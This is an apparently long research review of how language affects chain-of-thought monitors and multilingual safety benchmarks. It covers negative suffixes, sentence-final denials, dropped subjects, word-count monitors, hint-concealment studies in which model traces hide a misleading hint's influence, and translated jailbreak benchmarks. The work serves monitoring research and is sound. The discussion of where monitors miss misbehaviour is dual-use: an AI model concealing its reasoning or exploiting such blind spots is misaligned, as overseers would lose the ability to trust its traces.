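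Güven and colleagues suspect that the early difficulty in Turkish comes from tokenization. The small models' tokenizer gives *duymadı* ("didn't hear") and *duymayı* ("hearing", as an object) the same first token, *duyma*, although the suffix *-ma* means "not" only in *duymadı*. Another small model, whose tokenizer splits both words before *-ma*, scored 75.5% with less data. Persian and Czech mark negation at the start of the verb, where tokenizers split words more reliably.

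A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that a monitor will understand a refusal. The test measures whether a model notices a missing negation when another word in the sentence requires one, but a refusal such as *Testi silmeyeceğim* ("I will not delete the test") contains no such word.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models share a representation of negation across languages. The researchers found a direction for negation much as Aziz and colleagues found one for harm, using 150 negative sentences and their positive counterparts in each of four languages. When they added the direction found in English while models translated positive sentences from French, Vietnamese and Chinese into English, 93% to 100% of the translations became negative in three of the six models. The effect also extended to Russian, Hindi,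 Arabic and Indonesian. But all eight languages normally negate verbs with separate words, so the result may not hold for Turkish, which uses a suffix.

English does have negation inside words, as in "unable" and "careless". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) found that training BERT-large, an older language model, on such words raised its accuracy on questions about negation from 46.8% to 50.1%. The same amount of training on separate words such as "not" raised it to 48.3%. Training on words like "unable" may have helped more because each of them is rare. The Turkish negative suffix *-ma-* attaches to almost any verb, so it is very common in text even if it is rare on a particular verb.

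### Denials at the end of the sentence

In Japanese and Korean, a sentence can describe an action in full before denying it:

- Japanese: *Tesuto o sakujo suru tsumori wa nai* (test OBJECT delete do intention TOPIC not-exist), "I have no intention of deleting the test"
- Korean: *Teseuteureul sakjehaji anketda* (test-OBJECT delete not-will), "I will not delete the test"

This shouldn't matter to a monitor that reads the whole trace before scoring it. It could matter to a streaming monitor, which scores text as the model writes it. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can produce a new probability P after each token, based only on the text x₁ to x_t so far, and flags that position if P reaches a threshold τ. If one flag is enough to stop the model, the system acts whenever

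max over t of P(unsafe | x₁, …, x_t) ≥ τ

If the probability is 0.8 after *sakujo suru* ("delete") and falls to 0.1 after *nai*, the streaming monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises a false alarm that a monitor reading the full sentence would avoid. English can cause the same error with "I could delete the test, but I won't", and Korean also has a short negation, *an*, that comes before the verb. The languages would therefore differ in how often the problem occurs.

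A developer can largely avoid the problem by waiting until the end of each sentence to check it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this because token-by-token checks often judge incomplete text. *PGuard* instead can optionally send flagged text to a second guard that reasons about it, which could remove the flag if the text includes the denial. Neither method helps much if the denial comes several sentences later, but that can happen in any language.

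Existing evaluations are poorly suited to detecting an effect of word order. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of how quickly the streaming version of Qwen3Guard reacts to unsafe text. The test used labels for whole sentences because annotators often disagreed about which token made the text unsafe, so it can't show whether the guard reacted too early within a sentence. The report also lists the best earlier F1 scores on RTP-LX prompts: 0.90 for Japanese, 0.87 for Korean, 0.89 for Spanish and 0.75 for Indonesian, whose word order is close to English. These scores show no sign of a penalty for late verbs, but a high F1 on RTP-LX can hide many false alarms, the error expected here.

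Grammar tests don't show a general difficulty with late verbs either. Turkish, Hindi, Urdu and Persian normally put the verb last, and the multilingual models in *BLiMPPI* scored at least 94% in each, compared with an average of 92% across all 33 languages. The benchmark doesn't include Japanese or Korean, but *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in both languages on sentences where a clause could describe either of two nouns. Models were biased towards the English reading in Korean but not in Japanese, so the languages' shared word order didn't lead to the same behaviour.

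A final negation can also mislead a monitor that has read the whole sentence. *Tesuto shika kesanakatta* (test only delete-NOT-PAST) means "I deleted only the tests". The verb is negative, but combined with *shika* it means that the deletion happened. A monitor that relied on the negative ending would miss the confession. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) found that larger models generally drew the right conclusion from sentences with *shika*, while smaller ones often failed. Small guard classifiers may therefore be more likely to make this mistake than monitors built on frontier models.

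### Sentences that don't say who acted

The Chinese sentence *Yǐjīng shān le cèshì* (already delete COMPLETED test) means that someone has already deleted the test. It has no subject, so in a trace it could be the agent's admission or a description of what the user did. Turkish also drops subjects, but its verb endings usually identify the person, as in *sildim* ("I deleted") and *sildi* ("he, she or it deleted"). Chinese, Japanese and Korean verbs have no such endings.

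Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested seven models on omitted pronouns in Chinese news, blogs and conversations. In one test, the models translated 120 passages with 269 omitted pronouns into English, and two bilingual annotators judged whether each pronoun was translated correctly. The models got 35% to 44% right. Much of the difficulty lay in noticing the omissions, since accuracy rose to between 43% and 79% when the researchers marked where the pronouns were missing. DeepSeek-R1 improved the most, from 36% to 79%.

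These results probably exaggerate the problem for monitors. The missing subject in a trace is often the agent itself, which makes it easier to infer than in a phone conversation that may involve several people. A monitor can also recognise a dangerous plan without producing a correct English pronoun. Traces from teams of agents are closer to the conversations in the test, because a monitor may have to decide which agent deleted a file. Li and colleagues tried using language models to grade the translations, but found them unreliable at judging whether the missing pronouns had been filled in correctly. All seven models in the test are well behind the best models of late 2026.

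When a sentence omits its subject, the grammar sometimes shows who is meant. In Japanese, *keshitai* ("want to delete") normally expresses the speaker's own wish, and someone else's wish needs a different form. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 10 billion parameters often mishandle this kind of restriction, and attributes this to tokenizers that split the relevant words inconsistently. A monitor with the same weakness could miss a clue that a Japanese reader would use.

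### Monitors that count words

A monitor doesn't have to be a language model. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, compared GPT-5.2 monitors with simpler methods, including one based only on word frequencies. That method, TF-IDF, gives word w in trace d the weight

weight(w, d) = (count of w in d) × log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of traces and n_w is the number that contain the word. A word that is frequent in one trace but rare elsewhere gets a high weight. A simple classifier then learns which weighted words go with each label.

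The nine tasks included predicting whether a model would soon stop reasoning and detecting whether it had copied a hint. On six of them, a method based on word frequencies or probes on the model's activations outperformed every LLM monitor. When predicting whether reasoning would stop, the LLM monitors did worse than chance on unfamiliar data, partly because they almost always answered yes. The sample traces are in English, and most of the tasks don't involve harmful plans.

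A monitor that relies on word counts could work less well in Turkish than in English. The English verb "delete" has only four forms. Arnett and Bergen (2024) note in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* that a single Turkish root may have millions. Suppose a training set mentions deletion 400 times, spread evenly across the forms that appear. Each of the four English forms would have 100 examples, but if 40 Turkish forms appeared, each would have only ten. The monitor would give no weight to a form that never appeared in training.

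Reducing every word to its root would solve the shortage but also erase *-me-*, so "I will delete" and "I will not delete" would look the same. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) uses a program that analyses word structure and adds a mark to the root when it finds a negative suffix. A developer could do the same for a trace monitor. The problem doesn't apply directly to LLM monitors, because they process sequences of tokens and can recognise parts of words they haven't seen before.

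### Morphology and the amount of text

Arnett and Bergen asked whether complex word-building makes a language harder for models in general. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which usually add a separate suffix for each piece of grammatical information, with fusional languages such as Spanish, where one ending may carry several. The *-o* in *hablo* ("I speak"), for example, marks both the person and the tense.

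Arnett and Bergen found in three separate analyses that models did worse in agglutinative languages. The first reanalysed an older study of 50 languages. The second used benchmark scores from multilingual models and adjusted for the amount of training data. The third compared 1,989 small single-language models, covering 252 languages, trained on matching numbers of tokens. Arnett and Bergen then tested three possible causes.

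In a test of 22 languages, tokenizers split words at the chosen boundary between word parts more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if models did worse on agglutinative languages because tokenizers split their words in the wrong places. Agglutinative texts also took 3.5% more tokens, but length in tokens didn't predict model performance. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary accounted for a small part of the performance gap.

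The third possible cause was the amount of training text. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens may still have seen different amounts of information, because some languages need more bytes to express the same content. Arnett and Bergen therefore used models whose training data had been adjusted for this difference. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that differences in the amount of data, rather than morphology, explain the gap.

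Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The adjusted models also had different tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and training texts, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three tests of possible causes. A p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that the gap is zero. The three researchers also argue that perplexities from models of different languages aren't directly comparable, which weakens both Arnett and Bergen's explanation and some of the evidence for the gap itself.

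Their criticism of the boundary test matters for negation because the test checked only one boundary per word, usually the one between the stem and its suffixes. It would miss an error between the negative suffix *-ma-* and the future suffix in *yapmayacağım*. Poelman and colleagues tested a different Turkish tokenizer on words with at least three parts, and it found only 28% of the boundaries between suffixes. Yet the one-gigabyte Turkish model in *BLiMPPI*, from the same family as that tokenizer, scored 93%. Badly placed splits evidently don't stop a model from learning negation if it has enough text.

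### Sharing grammar with the training language

A classifier trained mostly in English may handle other languages better when their grammar resembles English. In an early test of this idea, *Event Extraction in Basque*, Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2024) trained a small multilingual model in one language to extract events from text, then tested it in another. The model had to find entities such as people and places, the words that name an event, and each entity's role in the event.

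Across 72 language pairs, they estimated how much it helped to share each feature:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here, s is the score relative to other scores in the same test language, and fᵢ is 1 if the two languages share feature i and 0 otherwise. Sharing a script mattered most across the three tasks. Similar morphology helped in finding entities and events, and similar word order in working out who did what to whom.

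The last task is the closest to monitoring, because a monitor has to distinguish the agent deleting the user's file from the user deleting the agent's. But the evidence that word order matters is weak. When the test language was Basque, which usually puts the verb last, training in Korean gave an F1 of 15 out of 100 on this task, and training in English gave 14. The four languages with English-like word order also shared Latin script and fusional morphology, so the regression had little data to separate the effects of these features. Zubillaga and colleagues used a model far smaller than a current LLM monitor, and their results are more relevant to guard classifiers trained on English examples.

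### An experiment within one language

Turkish offers a way to test the effect of a negative suffix without comparing languages, because it can also express negation with a separate word, *değil*. Researchers could write traces in three versions that differ only in the agent's final decision:

- *Testi sileceğim*, "I will delete the test"
- *Testi silmeyeceğim*, "I will not delete the test", with a suffix
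- *Testi silecek değilim*, "I'm not going to delete the test", with a separate word

The version that negates with a suffix and the version that negates with a separate word use the same language, script and tokenizer. If a monitor has trouble with the suffix, it should raise more false alarms on the suffix version. Suppose that, in 400 sets of traces, it flags only the suffix version in 60 sets and only the separate-word version in 20. If the form of negation made no difference, those 80 sets should split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 would almost never occur by chance.

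The monitor might also flag one phrasing more often for reasons unrelated to negation. To check for this, half the traces should involve a harmful omission, such as *Kullanıcıya söylemeyeceğim* ("I won't tell the user"). A monitor that overlooks the suffix would miss more harm in the suffix version of these traces, while one biased against the suffix phrasing would flag it more often in both halves. Native speakers should write the traces, because *silecek değilim* is more emphatic than *silmeyeceğim* and won't sound natural everywhere.

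Researchers should run the same traces through several guard classifiers and LLM monitors with different tokenizers. If only the small guards do worse on traces with the suffix, developers could fix the problem with a larger model or more Turkish training data. If no monitor does worse on them, negative suffixes are unlikely to explain why those monitors fail in Turkish.

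## The view that the traces differ, not the monitors

Monitors could miss more in some languages because the traces themselves are less informative, rather than because scarce data, fragmented text or unfamiliar grammar makes them harder to read. If a model's Turkish traces contain less than its English ones about how it reached an answer, even a monitor that read Turkish perfectly would miss more in Turkish. More training data or a better tokenizer for the monitor wouldn't help. Developers would have to change the model that writes the traces, or monitor its activations instead.

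Traces can be unfaithful in any language, so testing this view requires comparing non-English traces with English traces from the same model. The studies below examine traces directly, so they are closer to monitoring than tests on chat prompts are. But they use exam questions and mathematics problems, and none measures how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in each language.

### Misleading hints in 13 languages

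A common test of faithfulness adds a misleading hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its trace gives some other reason, the trace leaves out what determined the answer. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, ran this test in 13 languages on 16 models from seven families. When the correct answer is A, a simple hint might tell the model that the answer is C. A complex hint leads to C through a calculation. It sets A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, and tells the model that the correct letter is the one numbered (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4.

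Their main measure, the deception rate, covers only answers that follow the hint:

deception rate = (hinted answers whose trace hides or distorts the hint's role) / (all hinted answers)

The average was 95.9% across models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and the reported failures were strongest in low-resource languages. Fewer models chose C when given complex hints, but the traces of those that did usually still misrepresented why. Among closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were near the maximum in many settings, while GPT-5-mini did somewhat better with complex hints.

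One of their examples fits this view well. In its trace, GPT-OSS-120B correctly works out the size of a planet relative to its star, dismisses the hint as a "nonsense hidden instruction" and settles on option A, but its final output gives C. A monitor that read only the trace would find nothing wrong, however well it handled the language. One that also read the output could at least detect the mismatch.

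In another example, Qwen3-32B ranks five chemicals correctly and reaches A. It then considers the hint, sets both K and Q to 1 for no good reason, and changes its answer to C. Onyame and colleagues count this as deception because the model made up a procedure to fit the hinted answer. Yet the trace shows the hint, the switch and the made-up values, so an attentive monitor could flag this case much more easily. The researchers attribute 67% of failures to invented procedures, so the deception rate overstates how often a reader cannot see the hint's influence.

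### How much of the rate could come from language

The 95.9% average pools all 13 languages, so it doesn't show whether language matters. Since no rate can exceed 100%, even the worst language is at most 4.1 points above the average. Onyame and colleagues describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum. If the English ones are too, the study shows that models misrepresent hints in general, with almost no room for other languages to be worse. It would support a language effect only if the English rate were well below the rest. The four example traces in the paper are all in English, so the failure doesn't require another language.

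The higher rates in low-resource languages could also come from ordinary mistakes. Let q be the share of questions on which a model would choose C without any hint, and h the extra share on which the hint makes it choose C. Let d be the share of those extra answers whose traces conceal the hint. When a model would have chosen C anyway, its trace has no reason to credit the hint, but the test can still count the answer as deceptive. The measured rate is then

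(q + hd) / (q + h)

If q and h are both 10% and d is 50%, the measured rate is 75%. In a language where the model makes more mistakes, q might be 20%, which would raise the measured rate to 83% even though the model disclosed the hints that influenced it just as often. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

Another result from the same study suggests that confusion plays a part. With complex hints in low-resource languages, fewer of the changed answers were C, which the hint supports, and more were B or D. A model that moves from A to B in Swahili because of the hint has probably failed to follow the instruction, and its trace may be muddled without concealing anything.

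### A hint with undefined letters

The complex hint is also incomplete, because it gives values for A to D but not for K and Q. The natural way to continue the pattern is to number the whole alphabet from zero. K is then 10 and Q is 16, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which gives C. A model that doesn't think of this has to invent values or ignore the hint, so the test itself causes some of the invented procedures.

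In the published example, Claude Haiku 4.5 solves a chemistry problem and reaches A. It then interprets an incomplete instruction by trying K = 10 and Q = 16, which gives C. Three other interpretations give D, A and C, and the model presents the two that give C as convergence on the right letter. Onyame and colleagues treat this as a search biased towards the hinted answer. Dismissing the other results is weak reasoning, but the model's first attempt was the most sensible reading of the instruction, and all four attempts are in the trace.

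*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) used similar hints in English that included the missing definition, "A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, and so on". Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. Each model was tested on 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint.

Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than it chose the same wrong answers with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. When models did follow complex hints, they usually wrote out the calculation. In a wider set of tests with five types of computed hint, including long multiplication and logic puzzles, the share of hint-following traces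 that didn't mention the hint was at most 30% for every combination of model and task.

These numbers are far below 95.9%, but the two studies would classify some traces differently. Dhoot's judge, a language model, counts a trace as open if it carries out the decoding, for instance by writing the values of the letters and the remainder. Qwen3-32B's trace about the five chemicals would probably pass that test, but Onyame and colleagues count it as deception. The studies also use different denominators. If a model follows the hint on 5 of 100 questions and conceals it on 4 of those 5, its deception rate is 80%, but it conceals a hint on only 4% of all questions.

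Dhoot's results also vary greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do the long multiplication without writing anything down, while most of the other models needed their traces. Whether a model needs its trace might also depend on the language. A model that can add two numbers silently in English may have to write out the sum in Telugu, so its Telugu trace would reveal more than its English one. Running the fully defined hints in all 13 languages, on questions each model can answer in that language, would test this directly.

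### How early the answer forms

Onyame and colleagues also looked inside the models to see when they settled on an answer. They calculated how strongly the model favoured each of the four answer letters at each point in the generated text. They report that models often commit to the hinted answer within the first 15% of generation. In GPT-OSS-120B, C dominated early when a simple hint led to a final answer of C. With a complex hint, A could rise before C overtook it.

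A high early probability for C may reflect the prompt, which has just presented C as the answer, rather than a decision. In some cases where GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered A, A and C competed along the way. A trace can also be faithful despite early commitment, since a model can settle on C at once and then write that it did so because of the hint. The finding matters for monitoring only when the trace presents later reasoning as the cause of the answer.

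Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured early answers without using misleading hints. They gave reasoning models 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages and made them reason in the language of the question. They cut each trace off at every tenth of its length and had the model answer immediately from the part that remained. A model that answered correctly before the answer had appeared in the trace had worked out or remembered the answer before writing it down.

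Let a(r) be the share of problems the model solves from the first fraction r of its trace. Let g(r) be the share of those solved problems for which that part of the trace already contains the answer. The average accuracy over all cut-off points is the integral of a(r), and the part that comes before the answer appears is

∫₀¹ a(r)[1 − g(r)] dr

The table shows both for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the second divided by the first in the last column.

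| Language | Average accuracy from partial traces | Part before the answer appears | Share before the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the scores in the third column that models form answers early much more often in high-resource languages. If so, English traces would be less informative than Swahili or Telugu ones, the opposite of what this view predicts. But the last column shows that Swahili and Telugu score lower mainly because the model solves fewer problems in them. Among the correct answers from partial traces, the share that comes before the written answer is about as high in Swahili and Telugu as in English.

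The model had probably memorized some of its early answers. The researchers took problems that the model had solved without a trace and changed one number in each, which usually changed the correct answer. The model still gave the old answer in 32% of the English cases and 37% of the Swahili ones.

Problem difficulty and training made a larger difference than language. On competition problems, the score for early answers fell to 0.06 in English and to 0.04 or less in every other language, so models rarely reached a correct answer before writing it down. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base model but with different further training, scored just 0.11 in English on the school problems. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it, so a monitor would also see the answer early.

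### What happens when researchers edit the trace

If a model's answer depends on its trace, damaging the trace should change the answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the same four researchers, Zhao, Liu and colleagues, damaged traces on the school problems by cutting out the first, middle or last third, or by changing a number in the last sentence. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model lost when the number was changed.

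| Model | English | German | Japanese | Thai | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 87% | 92% | 83% | 82% | 86% | 58% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 80% | 77% | 82% | 67% | 81% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 16% | 65% | 72% | 75% | 71% | 73% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 84% | 88% | 82% | 72% | 87% | 73% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 44% | 59% | 49% | 76% | 13% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 22% | 27% | 23% | 24% | 15% |
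| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 23% | 13% |

Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. That would make non-English traces more faithful, but the pattern is strong only in R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B. The two smallest models are about as sensitive in English as in German, and R1-Llama-70B is least sensitive in Chinese. The two Qwen3 models mostly ignored the wrong number in every language, and the researchers suspect that these models had seen the problems in training.

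A large loss of accuracy may also reflect poor error-checking rather than faithfulness. A model loses a lot of accuracy if it copies a wrong number, but none if it notices and corrects the error. R1-Qwen-32B repeated the planted number in 12% of English cases, 43% of German ones and 61% of Thai ones, so it may be better at checking its work in English. The test also doesn't show whether the undamaged traces would have reported a hidden influence on the answer.

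Removing the last third of the trace gave a much less consistent difference between languages. R1-Qwen-32B lost 27% of its accuracy in English, 35% in German, 25% in Thai and 43% in Swahili. In Telugu, accuracy rose from about 18% to 40%, so the end of the trace had often led the model away from the right answer.

That result fits other evidence that the reasoning itself is worse in some languages. When the researchers swapped traces between languages, R1-Qwen-14B answered 87% of Telugu questions correctly with Chinese traces but 40% of Chinese questions with Telugu traces. Translating Swahili and Telugu traces into English usually made them more helpful without changing their content, so part of the difference came from how well the model could use text in each language. Bad arithmetic in Telugu doesn't hide anything from a monitor, but it could make honest mistakes harder to tell from deliberate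 ones.

### Traces that don't support their answers

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for a different fault, in which the reasoning leads to one answer and the model gives another. They collected about 65,000 traces from six models on exam questions in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean, and used Cohere's Command R+ to translate the non-English traces into English. They then removed the final answers and had Llama-4-Scout choose the option the reasoning supported, or mark the reasoning as inconclusive. The trace inconsistency rate is the share of traces for which this choice differed from the original model's answer.

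They report that the rate was at least twice as high in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. For traces that Llama-4-Scout wrote, the rates were 2.6% in English, 4.0% in Spanish, 3.7% in Ukrainian, 6.1% in Arabic, 6.9% in Hindi and 12.6% in Korean. Ukrainian, which is written in Cyrillic, had a lower rate than Spanish. The four languages with non-Latin scripts average 7.3%, or 5.6% without Korean, against 3.3% for English and Spanish. Across the six models, the ratio of the non-Latin rate to the Latin rate ranges from 2.0 to 3.3 with Korean and from 1.6 to 2.2 without it.

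Korean deserves separate treatment because much of its excess comes from one subject. In world history, five of the models had inconsistency rates of 44% to 51% on Korean questions they answered correctly, compared with less than 1% in English. Korean rates in most other subjects were under 4%. A fault in the dataset is a more likely cause than a property of the Korean language or script, which would probably affect geography as well as world history. For example, if the Korean and English versions listed the answer options in different orders, a model could choose the right letter in Korean while the judge matched the same reasoning to a different letter in English.

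The results also look different once we separate right answers from wrong ones. The table averages the rates across all six models.

| Language | Script | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | Latin | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
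| Korean | Hangul | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

For right answers, the difference in inconsistency rates between scripts almost disappears outside Korean, and Ukrainian has the lowest rate. Most of the remaining gap comes from wrong answers, which are also more common in Hindi and Arabic than in English. Some of these traces may be more confused. But the judge may also pick the right answer from its own knowledge when a trace is vague, which would count as an inconsistency only when the model had answered wrongly.

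Translation could also add to the gap. A mistranslated date or negation can make sound Hindi reasoning seem to support a different option, while English traces aren't translated. Ovalle and colleagues had a native speaker check 30 translated Spanish traces, and two (about 7%) contained errors. That is more than twice the average inconsistency rate in Spanish, though many translation errors wouldn't change the judge's choice. The check didn't cover translations from Hindi or Korean.

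The judge's reliability is also in doubt. Two human annotators agreed on an answer for 24 traces, and the judge matched them on only 15. Yet it agreed with the models' own answers on about 97% of English traces. Either those 24 traces were unusually difficult, or people would find many more traces inconsistent than the judge did. Either way, a difference of two or three points between languages is hard to interpret.

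An inconsistent trace can be useful to a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning supports A but the answer is C, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. Traces that look consistent but give a false account of the model's reasons would be stronger evidence that non-English traces reveal less, but this test can't detect them.

### Comparing traces step by step

Even faithful traces can differ in the information they give a monitor. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* compares traces from six models in Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, using only pairs in which both answers are correct. A program splits each trace into steps and uses a multilingual language model to score how similar any two steps are. A score of 0 is typical of unrelated sentences, and a score of 1 is typical of a sentence and its translation.

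For each step in one trace, the program finds the best match in the other and averages the scores to get c₁. It repeats this in the opposite direction to get c₂. The similarity of the two traces is

S = 2c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

A trace that leaves out several steps gets a lower score, because those steps have no good match. Changing only the order doesn't affect S, so the study measures order separately.

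Average step-by-step similarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Comparing whole traces gave higher scores, from 0.77 to 0.86, because two traces on the same topic look alike even if their steps differ. In a small check of 120 pairs, bilingual readers judged whether two traces used equivalent reasoning. Their judgments agreed moderately with the step-by-step scores and not at all with the whole-trace scores. The differences they cited were mostly missing content, different levels of detail and a different order of steps.

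Traces would vary somewhat even if the language stayed the same, so the researchers also reworded each question in English and compared the two English traces. They did this for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 337 questions. On 272 of these questions, the two English traces were more similar to each other than an English trace was to its counterparts in other languages, by an average of 0.09. The scoring method itself gives higher similarity scores to pairs in the same language, but by no more than 0.024.

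This is the best evidence that changing the language changes the content of traces, because it has the English baseline that the hint study's average lacks. But the effect is modest. The two models averaged about 0.55 across languages in the main experiment, so an increase of 0.09 would put two English traces at about 0.64. Most of the gap between 0.55 and a perfect match would remain even with both traces in English.

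The differences between traces don't closely match differences in writing system. On academic multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6's Spanish and Russian traces had a similarity of 0.61, slightly higher than English and Spanish at 0.60. English and Chinese scored 0.58, while English and Vietnamese scored 0.55 despite their shared alphabet and similar word order. Scores for different language pairs aren't strictly comparable, and the ranking of the pairs changed between benchmarks.

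The steps that stated the answer matched less well than those in the middle, even though every pair reached the same correct answer. Traces also differed more on questions answered correctly in fewer languages. In a separate analysis of English traces paired with Chinese or Spanish ones, the researchers included pairs that shared a wrong answer. The least similar quarter of pairs contained 44% of these shared errors, compared with 25% expected by chance. Question difficulty explained much of this excess, so low similarity is a weak sign that something is wrong with a particular trace.

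The models in this study wrote numbered steps on request as part of their answers, as did most of the models that Ovalle and colleagues tested. But monitors often read the separate reasoning that a model produces before it answers. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two kinds of text in six models and finds consistent differences, including in the amount of backtracking and how conversational the style is. For some models, one or two such features were enough to distinguish the two kinds of text with over 90% accuracy. Language might therefore affect the separate reasoning more or less than it affects the numbered steps.

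Similarity also gives every step equal weight, while a monitor may need only one step to detect misbehavior. An agent's English and Hindi traces could describe a failing test quite differently but both include the plan to delete it. They could also match almost perfectly, except that the Hindi trace omits that plan.

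## The view that the tests misplace the failure

On this view, much of the reported difference between languages comes from the tests. To measure that difference, researchers usually translate English prompts, collect a model's answers and have another model grade them. Each step can create a false difference or hide a real one. For example, a bad translation can turn a dangerous request into an innocent one, and a grader can misjudge an answer in Javanese.

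Nearly all the evidence concerns whether chat models refuse harmful requests. It matters for monitors mainly because researchers would probably build multilingual monitor tests the same way.

### How safety benchmarks reach other languages

MultiJail and XSafety, two benchmarks from 2023, each cover ten languages. MultiJail has 315 English prompts with human translations into nine other languages. XSafety has about 28,000 prompts in total, and its developers used Google Translate for the translations. In MultiJail's original tests, the translation method made little difference to the average rate of unsafe answers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a rate of 10.2% with human translations and 11.2% with machine translations. But similar averages don't show that the same prompts kept their meaning with both methods.

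*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consist entirely of text by native writers, and most of the rest mix native, translated and synthetic text. Translation can hide a gap as well as create one. According to *LinguaSafe* (2025), translated prompts elicit much less toxic text from models than naturally occurring prompts in the same languages.

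In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English benchmarks into 11 languages. Translation models have their own safety training and sometimes refuse to translate a harmful request. In the two benchmarks that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first for various reasons, and repeated attempts with GPT-4o reduced the failures to four. If a team drops its failed translations instead, and many of them are refusals, the translated test will be milder than the English one.

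Their format checks also missed some errors. A later screening found that 1.2% of the translations it covered were still in English. Untranslated prompts in a Thai test set would make a model's Thai results look more like its English ones.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A plain rate of unsafe answers combines all these influences. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The Stanford team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at several randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail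 prompt ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million answers.

They modelled the probability that configuration j gives a safe answer to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The table explains each term and gives values for an invented example.

| Term | Meaning | English | Other language |
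|---|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | Discrimination: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |
| θⱼ | The model's general safety | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δⱼL | This model's own change in safety in the language | 0 | 0 |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | −2 | −2 |
| γL | Extra difficulty of the language for all prompts | 0 | 0.3 |
| τᵢL | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.6 |
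| P(safe) | σ(2.9) in English, σ(2.0) in the other language | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The share of unsafe answers rises from 5% to 12%, and two-thirds of the increase is specific to this prompt. A developer who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the model is weak in the language as a whole.

Percentages also depend on how hard the prompts are. If the hardness were 0.9 instead of −2, the same extra difficulty of 0.9 would lower the probability of a safe answer from 50% to 29%, a loss of 21 points instead of seven. Two benchmarks can therefore give very different language gaps even if changing the language adds the same difficulty in both.

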